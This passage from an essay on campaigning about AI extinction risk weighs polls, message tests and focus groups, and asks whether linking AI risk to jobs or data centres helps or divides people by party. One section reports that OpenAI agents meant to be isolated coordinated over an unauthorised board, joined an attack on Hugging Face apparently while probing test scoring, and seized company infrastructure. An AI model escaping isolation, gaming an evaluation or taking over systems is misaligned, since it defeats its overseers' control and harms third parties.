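| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 |

This pattern supports Ruthenis's claim that persuasion works best on people who are new to a subject. The fall among experts comes from only two people, so it means very little.

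The audience was unusually worried about AI from the start. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and 93 per cent already agreed that preventing extinction by AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40 per cent agreed. The typical AI researcher in a large 2023 survey put the chance of such a disaster at 5 per cent. This audience's estimate was ten times higher before Soares spoke.

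The study had no control group, and some people may have felt obliged to give a higher answer, even anonymously, after listening to a speaker for an hour. Soares was also both the speaker and an author of the study. Still, the newcomers' answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary people cannot listen to an argument about extinction. At least some people who came knowing little about it listened for an hour and said afterwards that they were more worried.

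Smaller tests point the same way but are weaker evidence. In Wilson's pilot, 80 per cent of readers said that a few minutes' reading had made them more supportive of federal rules on AI, but the pilot relied on readers to judge how their own views had changed. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a poll that showed Americans various arguments that AI is dangerous. The organisers call the poll "small and scrappy", and they ran it four times because the results were so confusing.

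### An article about familiar harms

Familiar harms can also change people's opinions of AI. In a May 2024 experiment funded by Georgia State University, about 3,000 Americans read either one of two mock news articles or only a short definition of AI, assigned at random. One article, of about 400 words, warned of harm to jobs, health care, education and public safety, suggesting, for instance, that students might never learn to write properly. The other described benefits in the same areas.

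The article about harms lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, twice as much as the article about benefits raised them. It also reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 points, but increased support for regulating it by only 0.21 points.

Readers of the article about harms became more likely to agree that scientists should understand all the problems AI might cause before releasing more of it. That is close to what people worried about extinction want, and the article increased support for it without describing an extinction. But it also made readers trust science slightly less, which is awkward for campaigners who rely on scientists to deliver their warnings.

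These results look larger than the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, but the comparison is unfair because a whole article should have more effect than five headlines and the two experiments used different questions. Earlier researchers tested a single sentence warning that AI would disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55 per cent among people who read it and 58 per cent among those who did not. The small difference could be due to the message's subject or its brevity.

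Another experiment tested messages about AI's effects on the environment, which many opponents of data centres complain about. Negative messages increased support for regulation, and it hardly mattered whether they came from a scientist or a journalist.

### The Hugging Face story

Two focus-group studies from summer 2026 may be the most useful test for a campaigner who wants to link familiar issues to extinction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which parts of a script they like.

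Engagious thought the script should start with present-day worries, use the trust this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and then ask for regulation. This made it a linked message that led to a direct one. The first groups heard the script on 28 and 29 July.

They liked its proposals whether or not they were worried about a future catastrophe. The proposals included government testing of AI systems, a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, and more local control over data centres. But the script did not make the catastrophe believable to conservatives. Its evidence was warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, even though Musk had campaigned for Trump.

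METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of this incident and tried the script again on 13 and 20 August. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Dangers that the earlier groups had dismissed as scaremongering now seemed plausible to these participants.

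Unlike messages about jobs, the story gives an example of AI systems doing what their makers had tried to prevent. Listeners no longer have to rely on a billionaire's word that this can happen. They also don't need to understand how engineers train a system to see that these engineers lost control of one for a while.

The story may not account for all of the improvement, because Engagious made other changes between the two rounds that could also have helped. It dropped the claim that AI makes people "dumber", which had failed to convince people who used AI and didn't feel any dumber, and said instead that AI was dehumanising. In the new script, Engagious also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by bringing up *The Terminator*, *2001* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious gives no scores or group sizes, so outsiders can't judge how large the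 effect was.

All the groups also heard about jobs, children and data centres before they heard about Hugging Face, and the story might have worked just as well without that introduction. Engagious set out to test whether starting with familiar worries could make people worry about catastrophe. Its clearest finding is that this approach didn't work with conservatives until they heard about a real event.

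The firm did at least test the other side's case, by playing participants a script promising that AI would bring longer lives, more food and a richer economy. They believed little of it, and were also unimpressed by the idea of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. This is mildly encouraging for campaigners, given how easily a strong counterargument can cancel a frame's effect, but Engagious itself considered the opposing arguments weak. Without prompting, some conservative men raised the stronger objection that China would not be bound by American rules. Most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

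Campaigners who use the Hugging Face story have to avoid exaggerating it. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how a test was scored, so the incident is good evidence that companies can temporarily lose control of their systems, but much weaker evidence that a future system would kill everybody. The story will also become less surprising as more people hear it, but campaigners have at least one other true story to use. According to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work*, OpenAI later revealed that its agents had worked together to take over some of the company's own infrastructure weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

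### Why might extinction have come last?

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail. They took these from research on other subjects and acknowledge that nobody had tested them on AI. The events of 2026 provide a rough check on these reasons.

Their main explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people anxious, and they protect themselves by dismissing the message and clinging to what they already believe. The results of the message test don't fit this explanation well. Weapons of mass destruction did better than existential risk, although they too could kill the person reading the message. Children was also one of the best themes, and in focus groups it kept leading people to mention teenagers who had killed themselves. If people avoid only thoughts of their own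 death, that could explain the result for children, but not the one for weapons.

Jacob Coxon's resignation posts in September 2026 warned that AI could kill everyone, and their enormous audience is a further difficulty for Trippenbach and colleagues' argument. Trippenbach and colleagues could reply that they expected bold warnings to attract attention and then be forgotten or rejected. Yet later that month, 73 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The question was easy to agree with, but the answers do not suggest that the public cannot bear the subject.

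People who reject the warning tend to give more ordinary reasons. In 2023, 31 per cent of respondents disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that preventing extinction by AI should be a global priority. The most common reason by far, given by 36 per cent of them, was that other problems mattered more, according to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. Another 23 per cent did not believe that AI would cause extinction, according to Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*. The survey can't rule out that people are avoiding thoughts of death, because they may not know they are doing it. Campaigners could do little about a deep fear of dying, but they can answer the stated objections with evidence.

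The second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. If a system's abilities doubled every four months, they would be 64 times as great after two years. Someone who expected every four-month period to add the same amount as the first would guess only seven times. This bias may well affect opinion about AI. In April 2026, about as many Americans thought AI already outperformed professionals at scientific research as thought it would do so in ten years.

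The bias might explain why people think the danger is far away, but it doesn't stop them from worrying about something that has already happened. The people who heard about Hugging Face did not have to predict anything.

The last explanation, that extinction has no connection with people's own lives, fits poorly with two pieces of evidence. Hardly anyone in the Engagious groups can have had a personal connection with Hugging Face, and most had not heard of the attack. Trippenbach and colleagues also think the "World Guardians", about 31 million people in five countries, are one of the easiest groups to mobilise. These people worry more than most about what AI will do to future generations, even though they think their own jobs are fairly safe.

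Trippenbach and colleagues also mention the availability heuristic, which fits the evidence better. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. In October 2025 most people could think of somebody who had lost a job or of a teenager harmed by a chatbot. There was no comparable example of AI escaping control then, but there was one by August 2026. If the lack of an example was the main problem, the same 18 messages might rank differently today, and a ranking more than a year old is a poor guide to what campaigners should say.

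### The comparison nobody has made

These studies are often quoted as rival answers to one question, when most of them asked different ones.

| Test | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Which messages do people prefer when they see several together? |
| Elsey and Moss | Which statements about AI do people already agree with? |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Do a few headlines about catastrophe change what people think AI could do? |
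| Hou and colleagues | Do people's views change after they read several alarming articles? |
| Kestin and Soares | Does an hour of argument move people who chose to hear it? |
| Georgia State experiment | Does an article about familiar harms turn people against AI? |
| Engagious | Which evidence makes a catastrophe sound plausible to conservatives and liberals? |

None of these studies randomly assigned people to read either a linked message or a direct one, then compared what the two groups believed about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi came closest, since some of their participants read about catastrophe and others about present-day harms. But their headlines about present-day harms did not mention extinction, so they were not linked messages.

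A proper test would need four groups. One would read a plain warning of extinction, one a message linking that warning to a familiar issue, one the familiar complaint alone, and one nothing about AI. The researchers would ask about extinction risk and voting priorities, give everyone the industry's best reply, and ask again a month later. They could also record how many people wrote to a representative and what they asked for.

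Such a test would not be very expensive. If answers varied as much as they usually do on a five-point scale, about 300 people in each group could detect an effect as large as the one Hoes and Gilardi found. Detecting a difference half that size between the linked and direct messages would take about 1,200 in each. The group that read only the familiar complaint would be especially useful, because a linked message is worth using only if people who read it become more worried about extinction than people who just read about jobs.

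## What is lost when the message is fitted to a familiar issue?

A campaigner who starts with jobs or electricity bills may well reach more people than one who starts with extinction, and more of them may agree, but some will agree with something the campaigner did not mean. A campaigner worried about extinction mainly wants people to believe that companies may build AI systems that nobody can control, and that those systems could kill everyone. A message about a familiar issue is worth using if it leaves more people believing this than a direct message would.

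### A simple model

You can compare two messages by multiplying the number of people each one reaches by the share it persuades to worry more about AI, then by the share of those people who keep the core claim. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Direct message | Linked message, core claim often kept | Linked message, core claim rarely kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
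| Share persuaded to worry more | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of those who keep the core claim | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| People left with the core claim | 30,000 | 60,000 | 15,000 |

The linked message persuades 300,000 people and the direct message only 40,000. Most of the linked message's audience could therefore misunderstand it, and it would still leave more people holding the core claim, as long as more than 10 per cent of those it persuades keep that claim.

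Much of that advantage comes from the linked message's larger audience. If a newspaper would print either version, both would reach the same million readers. The linked message would persuade 100,000 of them, and 20 per cent of those, or 20,000 people, would keep the core claim, compared with 30,000 for the direct message. Coxon's resignation posts showed that a message can reach a large audience without a familiar issue.

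The table also counts people who miss the core claim as having no effect, and the middle column has 240,000 of them. Some may support useful rules anyway, or be easier to persuade later. Others may use up politicians' attention on rules that do nothing about extinction. If each of the 240,000 does an eighth as much harm as a person who picks up the core claim does good, the linked message loses nearly all its advantage.

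Campaigners know roughly how many people they reach, and message tests give them some idea of whom they persuade. For example, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a randomised test on 3,467 British adults in which extinction scored 14 out of 100 for willingness to act, the lowest of the harms tested. Campaigners know much less about how many people retain the core claim, and the comparison between a message fitted to a familiar issue and a direct one can depend entirely on that number.

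### What survives retelling

Effective altruists had a version of this argument years before the current campaigns. In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, Vaughan (2017) explained why the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organisation that promotes the movement, had become sceptical of the mass media. Fidelity means how much of an idea survives when one person passes it to another. It depends on how many ideas a channel can carry, how deeply it can explain them, whether listeners can respond, and whether they are open to changing their minds. Political arguments on Twitter fail on all four counts, whereas long private conversations do well.

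The main example in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* is "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. The philosophy paper that argues for it is 15 pages long and considers, among other things, who would have done the job otherwise. Newspapers reduced the argument to headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Far more people saw the headlines than read the philosophy paper. Vaughan feared that people who disliked the crude version would be harder to win over later, even if they might have liked the real idea.

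*Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong*, by an activist with years of experience in political social media, accepts most of this but rejects the conclusion that a movement should stay off social media, because other people would then describe the movement's ideas less well. The activist has more sympathy for Vaughan's doubts about the mass media, but the same reply seems to apply there, since newspapers were going to write about AI and extinction whether or not careful people helped them.

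*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) measured how information about a risk changes as people pass it on. The first person in each of 15 chains read media articles on the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical. They discussed it with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on through up to ten people. In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the second person, and three reached the end, all distorted.

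People passed on the sense of danger more reliably than the facts. They repeated negative sentences more often than positive ones, and those who thought triclosan was risky tended to leave out the reassuring parts. When Moussaïd and colleagues simulated longer chains, the message after 50 retellings was usually either strongly alarming or strongly reassuring, depending largely on what people had believed at the start.

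Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, repeated the exercise with written messages and a more frightening subject. Seven chains began with balanced articles about nuclear power and seven with balanced ones about food additives. On average, 74 per cent of the statements people passed on about nuclear power were negative, compared with 65 per cent for additives. The nuclear messages became more negative as people passed them on, while the change for additives was too small to distinguish from chance.

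The researchers also tried to correct the messages halfway. In one branch of each chain, the sixth person read the original articles as well as the fifth person's message. These people distorted 20 per cent of statements, compared with 61 per cent in the other branch. But what they wrote about nuclear power was not significantly less negative. With only seven chains on each subject, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

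Neither experiment was about AI, and both began with balanced information, which a campaigner would not supply. Still, they suggest that alarm about AI will spread more easily than the reasons for it. That may suit someone who only wants AI to rank higher among voters' concerns, but it is a problem for anyone who needs voters to recognize which rules would reduce extinction risk. People retelling a message that links a familiar issue to advanced AI may also drop the part about advanced AI, so that "they can't control the chatbots that harm children, and the next ones could be far more dangerous" becomes "chatbots harm children".

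Choosing the right messenger may reduce the loss. In a study reported in *Through the Grapevine* (Carlson 2019), a national sample of Americans read either a news article or another person's message about it. Those who read the message learned the same facts as those who read the article if its writer was knowledgeable and shared their politics. Otherwise, they learned less. A union official or a minister who understands the argument for extinction risk may therefore help a campaign more than a larger number of people who have only seen its advertisement.

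### When "control" means something else

Suppose a canvasser says "We could lose control of AI", and the voter agrees. The canvasser means that a system might stop people from correcting it or switching it off, but the voter may mean that billionaires control AI, or that a computer now decides who gets a job interview.

The voter's meaning is common. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* describes focus groups in which young Americans worried that AI was shifting power and control from workers to companies and employers. The Americans who told AP-NORC that the government should keep AI under human control could have had either meaning in mind.

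One way to tell the two meanings of control apart is to ask what would solve the problem. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike and won a contract that stopped studios from replacing them with AI or making them rewrite AI-written scripts. The contract gave the writers back a good deal of control over their work, but it had no effect on whether an AI company could switch off its most powerful system.

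Someone who fears control by companies has not necessarily misunderstood anything, since that is a serious problem in its own right. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) worry that arguments about data centres hide what they see as the larger danger, which is the wealth and political influence of AI companies rather than extinction. Critics of a linked message can therefore agree that it leaves out the most important danger but disagree about what that danger is.

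A campaigner can avoid the ambiguity with a few more words. "The companies themselves may not be able to switch it off" is hard to mistake for a complaint about employers.

### Support for policies that don't reduce the risk

Local opponents blocked or delayed 75 data centre projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many projects as in the whole of 2025, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power*. A campaigner worried about extinction could easily mistake this for progress on reducing that risk.

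The blogger Andy Masley, who fears advanced AI but has spent much of his time correcting claims about data centres, doubts that banning their construction would slow AI much. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by about five to ten hours, even if nobody built the blocked data centres elsewhere, which companies often do. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a developer who withdrew a project from Matthews, North Carolina, and then proposed a similar one about a hundred miles to the north.

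Most data centres serve people who use existing models, so blocking them makes AI slower and more expensive for customers but does little to stop a company from training a more dangerous system. By Masley's account, companies train their most advanced models at perhaps a dozen sites, and he knew of no local campaign that had stopped one of those.

Masley thinks only a national moratorium with strict export controls would slow AI much. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's bill includes both, so his objection is much weaker against it than against the local campaigns. *Understanding AI* also suggests that a moratorium lasting until Congress passes AI laws would give several groups, including people worried about superintelligence, something to bargain with.

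A subtler danger is that politicians will get credit for the wrong policy. Masley imagines two candidates, one who wants to ban data centres and one who wants strict rules on the most dangerous AI models. He fears that voters will see the first as tougher on the industry. Once a data centre moratorium has passed, a bill on the models may look like an unnecessary second AI law. He admits that this is speculation, and voters might just as easily want both. But a message tied to a familiar issue attracts many people who care little about AI, and they have no strong reason to check what a law does.

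Participants in focus groups run by Engagious supported its proposals whether or not they feared a catastrophe, which gives some reason for optimism. If a campaign names a useful policy, people can support that policy without sharing the campaign's reasons. Conservatives in the groups also preferred specific measures to "more regulation", which gives campaigners another reason to be specific.

People's reasons for supporting a bill matter more once a legislature starts to amend it. Someone who wants AI tested because it might kill everyone will object if the tests become voluntary, but someone who merely thought testing sounded sensible may not notice.

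### Can a weak argument spoil a strong one?

Complaints about data centres' water use are very common but often exaggerated. Nearly two-thirds of the people who spoke about a proposed data centre in Howell Township, Michigan, in September 2025 mentioned water, according to Understanding AI. Masley discusses a widely read story about a data centre's construction that left readers wrongly thinking the centre's daily water use had dried up people's taps.

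Chong and Druckman found that a weak argument can push people towards the opposite view. This gives some support to the worry that campaigners who repeat weak arguments will lose trust, but the study did not test whether exaggerating one danger makes people doubt a warning about another.

Masley also thinks the environmental complaint can get in the way of the extinction argument even when nobody corrects it. He kept meeting people who had never tried a chatbot because they had heard chatbots were terrible for the environment, so they had missed the simplest evidence that AI might become dangerous, which is how quickly it improves. In his experience, such people often refuse to consider that AI might be powerful, which could make them harder to convince than someone who has never thought about it.

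### Does one danger distract from the other?

Hoes and Gilardi designed their headline experiments to test the critics' claim that extinction warnings distract people from present-day harms. The first experiment found the opposite, as headlines about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause present-day harms by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. The researchers then decided that "capacity" mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so the second experiment, in Britain and the United States, asked about these separately. It found a hint of distraction, with people who had read about catastrophe rating the impact of present-day harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale.

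That result narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because they had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. Even if none of the effects were real, three or four would be expected to pass the usual threshold by chance. The third and largest experiment repeated the question about impact and found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, which could also easily be chance.

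A few headlines therefore don't seem to make people forget about bias or unemployment. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* notes that Hoes called extinction warnings "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result, so she was not trying to help the people who give them.

But the experiments measured what people thought right after reading, and the critics are often more concerned about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented social and environmental harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* accepts that talking only about abstract future systems and playing down current harms could cause some distraction, but denies that talk of extinction has to do this.

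For campaigners who use linked messages, the more relevant question is whether stories about present-day harms make people less worried about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi were well placed to answer it, since one of their groups read only about present-day harms and everyone in their third experiment also rated catastrophe. But their main text doesn't estimate this effect, because they set out to test the critics' claim that stories about extinction distract from present-day harms. Their data are public, so someone else could make the comparison without a new experiment.

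Stories about present-day harms could either raise or lower worry about catastrophe. In the first experiment, worry about catastrophe seemed to slightly increase worry about present-day harms, and the reverse might also happen. But a story about a biased hiring program makes AI look stupid and badly managed, and readers may then find it harder to imagine AI outwitting them. Even a clear result would apply only to stories about the familiar harm alone. A linked message also mentions the larger danger, which might cancel any distraction.

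### Is it honest?

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects to the whole method. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he strongly disagrees with them. He is troubled by organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. He cites a large British study in which warnings about extinction did badly and warnings about subjects such as warfare, the environment, jobs and children did better, and he expects a flood of messages on those subjects as a result.

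A message can be tested on the public and still be true, and health departments test their posters too. Ng himself finds AI-enabled warfare alarming and calls job losses tragic. His charge is more convincing against a group that has worried about extinction for years and starts raising concerns about groundwater shortly after reading a poll. He suggests asking whether a group's position is consistent or changes with whatever seems likely to sway the public. That is a fair test of the group's sincerity, but not of whether its latest claim is true.

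Leahy and Gabe, who do fear extinction, are even stricter. They argue that anyone who hides a belief in a way that predictably misleads others is lying, whatever their intentions. They had in mind colleagues who privately wanted all work on human-level AI to stop but publicly supported milder rules. This made the people who publicly called for a stop look like a small fringe, which AI companies could then use against them.

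A commenter replied that supporting a second-best policy is not dishonest. Someone who would prefer a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and deceives nobody unless they deny wanting $20. This seems right, and it also applies to linked messages. A campaigner who worries more about extinction can talk about jobs at length without lying, but would be lying if they said "Jobs are what really worry us."

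Nate Soares makes a more practical case for candour in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He describes a dinner where people worried about extinction could only bring themselves to say that AI might help Iran build a nuclear weapon. The elected official they were talking to replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

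Soares also discusses SB 1047, a Californian bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the people writing it to say plainly that AI could cause extinction and to ask for much stronger rules. The legislature weakened the bill and the governor vetoed it in 2024. One of the bill's writers concluded that a slightly milder version might have survived. Soares concluded that the mild approach had made politicians suspicious, because people who really thought everyone might die would have asked for more than annual reports. He quotes Senator Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance, who treated AI rules as a threat to competition with China or a favour to large companies.

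He admits that the bill's failure fits both explanations. His other evidence is the praise he and Yudkowsky received for their book. Of the about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly and a sixth gave a qualified statement. But most elected officials declined to comment, and members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. This is evidence that blunt talk impresses some experts, but it is little evidence of how it would work on voters.

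People who want a broad coalition reply that allies don't need identical reasons. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that people worried about extinction should meet others in unions, churches and town halls, and work with them against the concentration of power even where their reasons differ. It also says they should admit to having an agenda. On this view, campaigners can start with other people's concerns as long as they are open about their own.

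Coalitions of this kind usually need a common demand. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points out that climate campaigners disagree about a lot but all want to slow and reverse warming, whereas Hollywood writers, opponents of data centres and researchers worried about superintelligence share no such aim. The organisers of a San Francisco protest in March 2026 found a small common demand, which was that AI companies agree to pause if all the others did. They left the details vague and drew about 200 people, far more than earlier American protests about AI safety. Speakers talked openly about extinction, and several also discussed chatbots and teenage suicide.

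Advocates may also be able to state the direct message simply enough for a mass audience. The researcher Rohin Shah argued that wide outreach would in practice slow AI only by creating a "mass delusion of incorrect beliefs". Kross (2024), in *Is principled mass-outreach possible, for AGI X-risk?*, replies that people can reach a sensible conclusion without understanding the technical argument. Kross's simpler argument is that companies are trying to build something smarter than humans, and experts disagree about whether it would kill us. Kross adds that we would lose everything if we carried on and the pessimists were right, whereas slowing down unnecessarily would only lose us some time.

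This argument is short, true to what its supporters believe, and might survive several retellings. It still needs a reason to think the danger is likely enough to take seriously, or people could use it to stop almost any new technology. Kross also advises campaigners to get the argument right the first time and not to base it on a detail that may turn out to be wrong.

But candour can drive away some members of a coalition. The labour journalist Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that when Bernie Sanders began talking about threats to human existence, some people on the labour left found it "alienating".

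## Does tying AI risk to political issues divide people by party?

In 2023, 45 per cent of American conservatives and 42 per cent of liberals told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61 per cent among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 per cent.

Until recently, Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried about AI in general. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that the shares of Republicans and Democrats who saw a high risk to society differed by less than two percentage points.

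By June 2026 there were signs that Democrats were more concerned about AI than Republicans. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 61 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited. The sample included only about 339 Republicans, so a gap of that size could be due to chance. In September, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans told YouGov that the risks of AI were very serious.

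The pollsters asked different questions, which may explain why the polls, in that order, seem to show a divide opening within a year. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes another September poll, for Politico, that found a smaller gap. In it, 70 per cent of Kamala Harris voters and 60 per cent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI would destroy humanity.

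### Why people can disagree about the danger and agree about the rules

The AI Policy Institute also asked voters to choose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation. Eighty-two per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans chose the standards. The parties were just as close on whether the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch.

Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 per cent and someone who puts it at 50 per cent may both want an off switch, especially if they give up nothing to have one.

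Republicans and Democrats may also want AI rules for different reasons. Republicans were more likely to support export controls on AI (72 to 61 per cent) and national-security testing of the most capable models (65 to 56 per cent). Democrats were more likely to want the government to lead on safety standards and to coordinate with other countries.

The wording made agreement easy, though, because one option was no regulation at all, which only 8 per cent of voters chose. The AI Policy Institute calls the party differences "negligible" and gives the widest as 11 points, but its own results include a gap of 14. Asked to choose between a local data centre with no AI rules and no data centre, 63 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans chose to ban it.

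Polls are better evidence of agreement when they mention a drawback. The University of Maryland gave people arguments for and against a treaty banning weapons that choose their own targets, including the argument that enemies might use such weapons anyway. Afterwards, 77 per cent of Democrats and 75 per cent of Republicans supported the treaty.

Quinnipiac University found that 86 per cent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Support that high limits how far the parties can differ. If everyone who did not support the standards were a Republican, and Republicans were only a third of the public, 58 per cent of Republicans would still be in favour.

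The parties differ much more when pollsters ask about stopping development or about the government's record. In an Annenberg survey described in The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. A Republican can want mandatory standards and still be reluctant to criticise a Republican administration for not setting them.

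| Question | Democrats, liberals or Harris voters | Republicans, conservatives or Trump voters | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders) | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI (The Brighter Side of News) | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 61% | 44% | 17 |
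| AI development should pause (Landymore) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| Mandatory standards rather than no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| A treaty banning autonomous weapons (University of Maryland) | 77% | 75% | 2 |

Voters in both parties broadly agree on safety standards, but many campaigners worried about extinction mainly want a pause or a ban. Fewer than half of Trump voters wanted a pause, and 40 per cent said companies should keep building powerful AI because of its benefits.

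### What might have caused the gap?

People may worry less about AI when their own side is in power. In 2023, with Joe Biden as president, about 59 per cent of Republicans and 46 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2025, with Donald Trump in office, Republican concern had fallen by nine points and the parties were level. In March 2025, 54 per cent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats, who had more faith in the European Union.

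But Anderson and Bishop also show that Democrats' concern rose from 31 to 46 per cent between 2021 and 2023, while a Democrat was president, and by only another five points over the next two years. The change of president therefore can't explain most of the increase among Democrats on this measure.

According to Axios (2026), OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. For Anthropic, which angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards on its technology, the gap was one point. People may be responding to a company's relationship with the president as well as to what it builds, though two companies provide little evidence.

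Party leaders' statements are another possible cause. Bernie Sanders often warns about extinction, while Trump has called such fears a hoax. If conservatives simply followed Trump, their concern should have fallen, but it barely changed. The summer's news about rogue systems may have raised their concern while Trump's reassurance lowered it by about as much, or neither may have affected them.

Republican leaders have also disagreed with one another. Politico's *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reports that Florida Governor Ron DeSantis opposed Trump's attempt to override state AI laws, and that the administration opposed a safety bill in Republican-run Utah. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI plan, told Politico that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the case for no regulation. Bolsen and colleagues found in their energy experiment that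 a party's endorsement mattered less when people heard that politicians in each party supported the law. Disagreement among Republican leaders may similarly have kept Republican voters from turning against AI rules.

When voters and leaders agree, it is hard to know who followed whom, because politicians also adopt positions their voters already hold. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that supporters of the Democrats in America and the Greens in Germany were more likely than other parties' supporters to want companies to moderate what AI systems produce. These views matched what their leaders said. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) shows that Republican local officials already supported AI regulation less than Democratic officials did in 2022 and 2023, before most of the campaigns to link AI risk to other issues.

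Those links could still have widened the gap. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely to call economic growth and competition with China highly important, and Democrats were more likely to say this about environmental harm. A campaigner who talks mostly about data centres' pollution therefore starts with a Democratic priority. Talking about jobs may also divide people by party, because most people in both parties want to protect workers but the parties disagree about how. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes research which found that people's opinions on how to respond to AI's effect on work, such as by paying for retraining, closely followed their existing politics.

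Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, explain how a new issue can come to divide people by party. They surveyed 129 state legislators' offices and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. Early bills often won support from both parties, partly because neither had a settled position on AI. Sponsors relied on academics rather than partisan groups, and placed their bills in policy areas where the parties had little history of fighting, which the researchers call "subsystem shopping".

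Cooperation became harder as AI became tied to issues the parties already fought over, as lobbyists became better organised, and as legislators moved from mild measures to strict ones. On this account, linking AI risk to a familiar political issue can draw it into an existing party dispute. Warning about extinction directly would not avoid the problem altogether, because preventing extinction requires strict rules. Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that passed, so we can't tell from their cases how often party disputes stopped a bill.

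News sources may also contribute to a party divide. Jacobson and colleagues cite research showing that left-leaning outlets tended to stress the risks of facial recognition, while right-leaning ones stressed its benefits for security and its abuse by foreign governments. However, people choose outlets that suit their politics, so a difference between the audiences' views would not show that the coverage caused it.

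A party gap could open even if politicians and journalists do nothing to cause it. In the nanotechnology experiment by Kahan and colleagues, liberals became more worried and conservatives slightly less worried after reading the same two paragraphs, which mentioned no party. Americans have learned a lot about AI since 2023, and their opinions of it may have divided according to their values in the same way.

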